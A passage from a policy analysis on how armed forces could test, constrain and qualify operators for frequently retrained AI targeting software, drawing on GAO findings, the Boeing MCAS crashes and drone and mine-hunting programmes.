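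A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) was less reassuring. It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and some were overseeing weapons outside their expertise. Staff told the GAO that this raised the risk of forces receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

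The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. The GAO wrote that several factors had contributed, so the cut in staff may not explain the whole drop. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reported that the office had limited oversight of a fast-track route for developing and fielding weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes were on the list in February 2026. Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid some of the tests the law requires.

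Thirty civilians covering 173 programmes would have almost six each, even if none did administrative work. If developers retrained the software weekly in just ten of those programmes, they would produce 520 versions a year, or about 17 per civilian. An office of this size could not evaluate every version, but it might manage to approve each programme's testing method and check some updates at random.

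Congress has objected, and its defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the department was still not meeting this requirement in August 2026 and had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. The two Democrats who signed the letter oppose the reorganisation, so their account is less neutral than the GAO's. By June 2026 the office had begun to analyse its workload.

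An armed force that wanted independent evaluators would therefore have to give them a separate office, the legal power to delay an update, and enough staff, data and secure workspace to use that power. A law helps, but the department cut this office's staff even though a statute already set out its main duties.

### Could an armed force avoid retraining people?

Training operators on each new version is only one way to protect people from unexpected software behavior. An armed force could instead restrict updates so that operators' existing expectations still hold, limit what the software can do in any version, or teach operators habits that apply to every version. Each would have affected the MCAS case differently.

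**Constraining updates.** Developers can already retrain a model so that it keeps most of its correct answers. An armed force could also reject any update that introduced more than a few errors on the groups of images where operators normally trust the model. Operators would then have less to relearn. But an enemy who changes tactics may still make operators' old expectations wrong, and a strict rule could block the netting update because it made a few extra mistakes on bulldozers.

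Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would feel the way pilots expected, and it did as long as the sensors worked. If a rule had required the MAX to respond to a failed sensor much as its predecessor did, and somebody had tested that failure, Boeing would have had to redesign MCAS. A recogniser would similarly need tests with a dirty lens, a weak signal and an enemy trying to deceive it.

A separate program, which retraining doesn't change, can set fixed limits on what the software may do. It might block any target within two kilometres of a hospital, or require a second sensor to confirm every vehicle. These limits apply even if the operator doesn't know about the latest version.

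A rule that both angle-of-attack sensors had to agree would probably have prevented both MAX crashes. A limit on each movement alone would have been much weaker, so the limit has to apply to the total effect. At the original 0.6 degrees per activation, five uncorrected activations would have moved the stabilizer 3 degrees, more than a single activation of the redesigned version would.

Limits work best when they don't depend on the model's output. A map can keep attacks away from a hospital whatever the recogniser identifies, but it can't protect a bulldozer on an open road. Requiring a person to approve the attack is also a limit, but it did not save the British Tornado. Tight limits can also prevent legitimate attacks, so commanders will sometimes want to loosen them.

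Operators could learn general habits for every update, such as treating the new version as unfamiliar, checking a fixed share of labels by hand, and beginning each mission by pointing the camera at a few known vehicles. These checks should happen on a schedule, even when everything seems normal, because operators may well miss a change. They would catch a large change in how the model labelled the unit's own trucks, but probably not an error that appeared only with bulldozers at dusk.

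Boeing expected pilots to treat unwanted trim as a runaway stabilizer out of habit, whatever the cause. Every 737 pilot had learned the procedure, but only one of the three crews used it successfully.

Training specific to the new version might have saved both aircraft. But unlike a sensor comparison, it would have depended on Boeing's candour and on every crew responding correctly.

It therefore seems best to set limits first, then constrain updates unless that would block something urgent, and then train operators on each version to handle the dangers that remain. If an armed force began with training, its operators could have to make up for faults that an engineer could have removed.

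### Where version-specific qualification looks workable

Whether qualification can keep up depends mainly on how long a version stays in service compared with how long operators take to qualify on it. Suppose an armed force installs each version at once and trains people afterwards. The share of the version's life during which they are qualified is:

*share = 1 − (time to qualify ÷ time between versions)*

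If the time to qualify is longer than the time between versions, the share is zero. The figures below are hypothetical:

| Weapon | Time between versions | Time to qualify | Share of the version's life with qualified operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence system | 2 years | 2 months | 92% |
| Large armed drone | 30 days | 10 days | 67% |
| Small drone updated in the field | 6 days | 10 days | 0% |

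The force can do better by waiting to install each version until its operators are ready. For the missile defence system, this means using software up to two months older than the newest release, which would often be acceptable. For the small drone, the force would have to skip some versions. For instance, it could qualify people on every fourth version and install a new one every 24 days.

Large air defence systems are probably the best candidates for version-specific qualification. Their crews already attend specialist schools, their software comes in numbered releases, and one mistake can destroy an airliner. The MQ-9's rules for major software changes suggest that such qualification could also work for large armed drones, if developers group their updates.

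Having few crews makes training cheaper but evaluation harder. If a weapon has 40 crews, the military might not be able to spare the 59 untrained operators needed to show that fewer than 5% would fail. The evaluators would have to accept a less certain result or use recently retired operators.

The Navy's mine-hunting drones fall in between. A small group of specialists uses them and retraining is fast, but many updates adapt the recogniser to a particular seabed. The Navy could treat the models for different waters as variants and train sailors on the one for the waters they're about to search.

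But training can't solve every problem there. If sailors see only the images the recogniser has flagged, they will never see a mine it missed, however well they know the version. The Navy could have them check a random sample of the unflagged images, or send a drone over the same area twice.

Qualifying each operator on every version looks unrealistic for cheap drones that units update in the field. There may be thousands of operators, and some will have had only basic training. Instead, one specialist in each unit could study each update and decide whether to install it, much as MQ-9 engineers first train a small group of instructors. Fixed limits would have to provide most of the protection, and the label a drone gives a target should not be enough on its own to justify an attack.

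The evidence for this division is indirect. Decades of differences training show that people can qualify on successive variants when changes are infrequent and someone can describe them. Project AMMO shows that developers can retrain a model faster than any existing process could approve its users. But AMMO's models are used to find mines, not to choose people or vehicles to attack. Neither case shows how much version-specific training would reduce an operator's mistakes with a retrained weapon.

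More time between releases makes it possible to qualify each one, but a commander who wants the software immediately may still field it before testing is finished. The operational tests of the Navy's H14 and H16 fighter software were about two years apart, yet the Navy fielded H16 before it had finished testing it. A drone unit would have far less time to test a weekly update.
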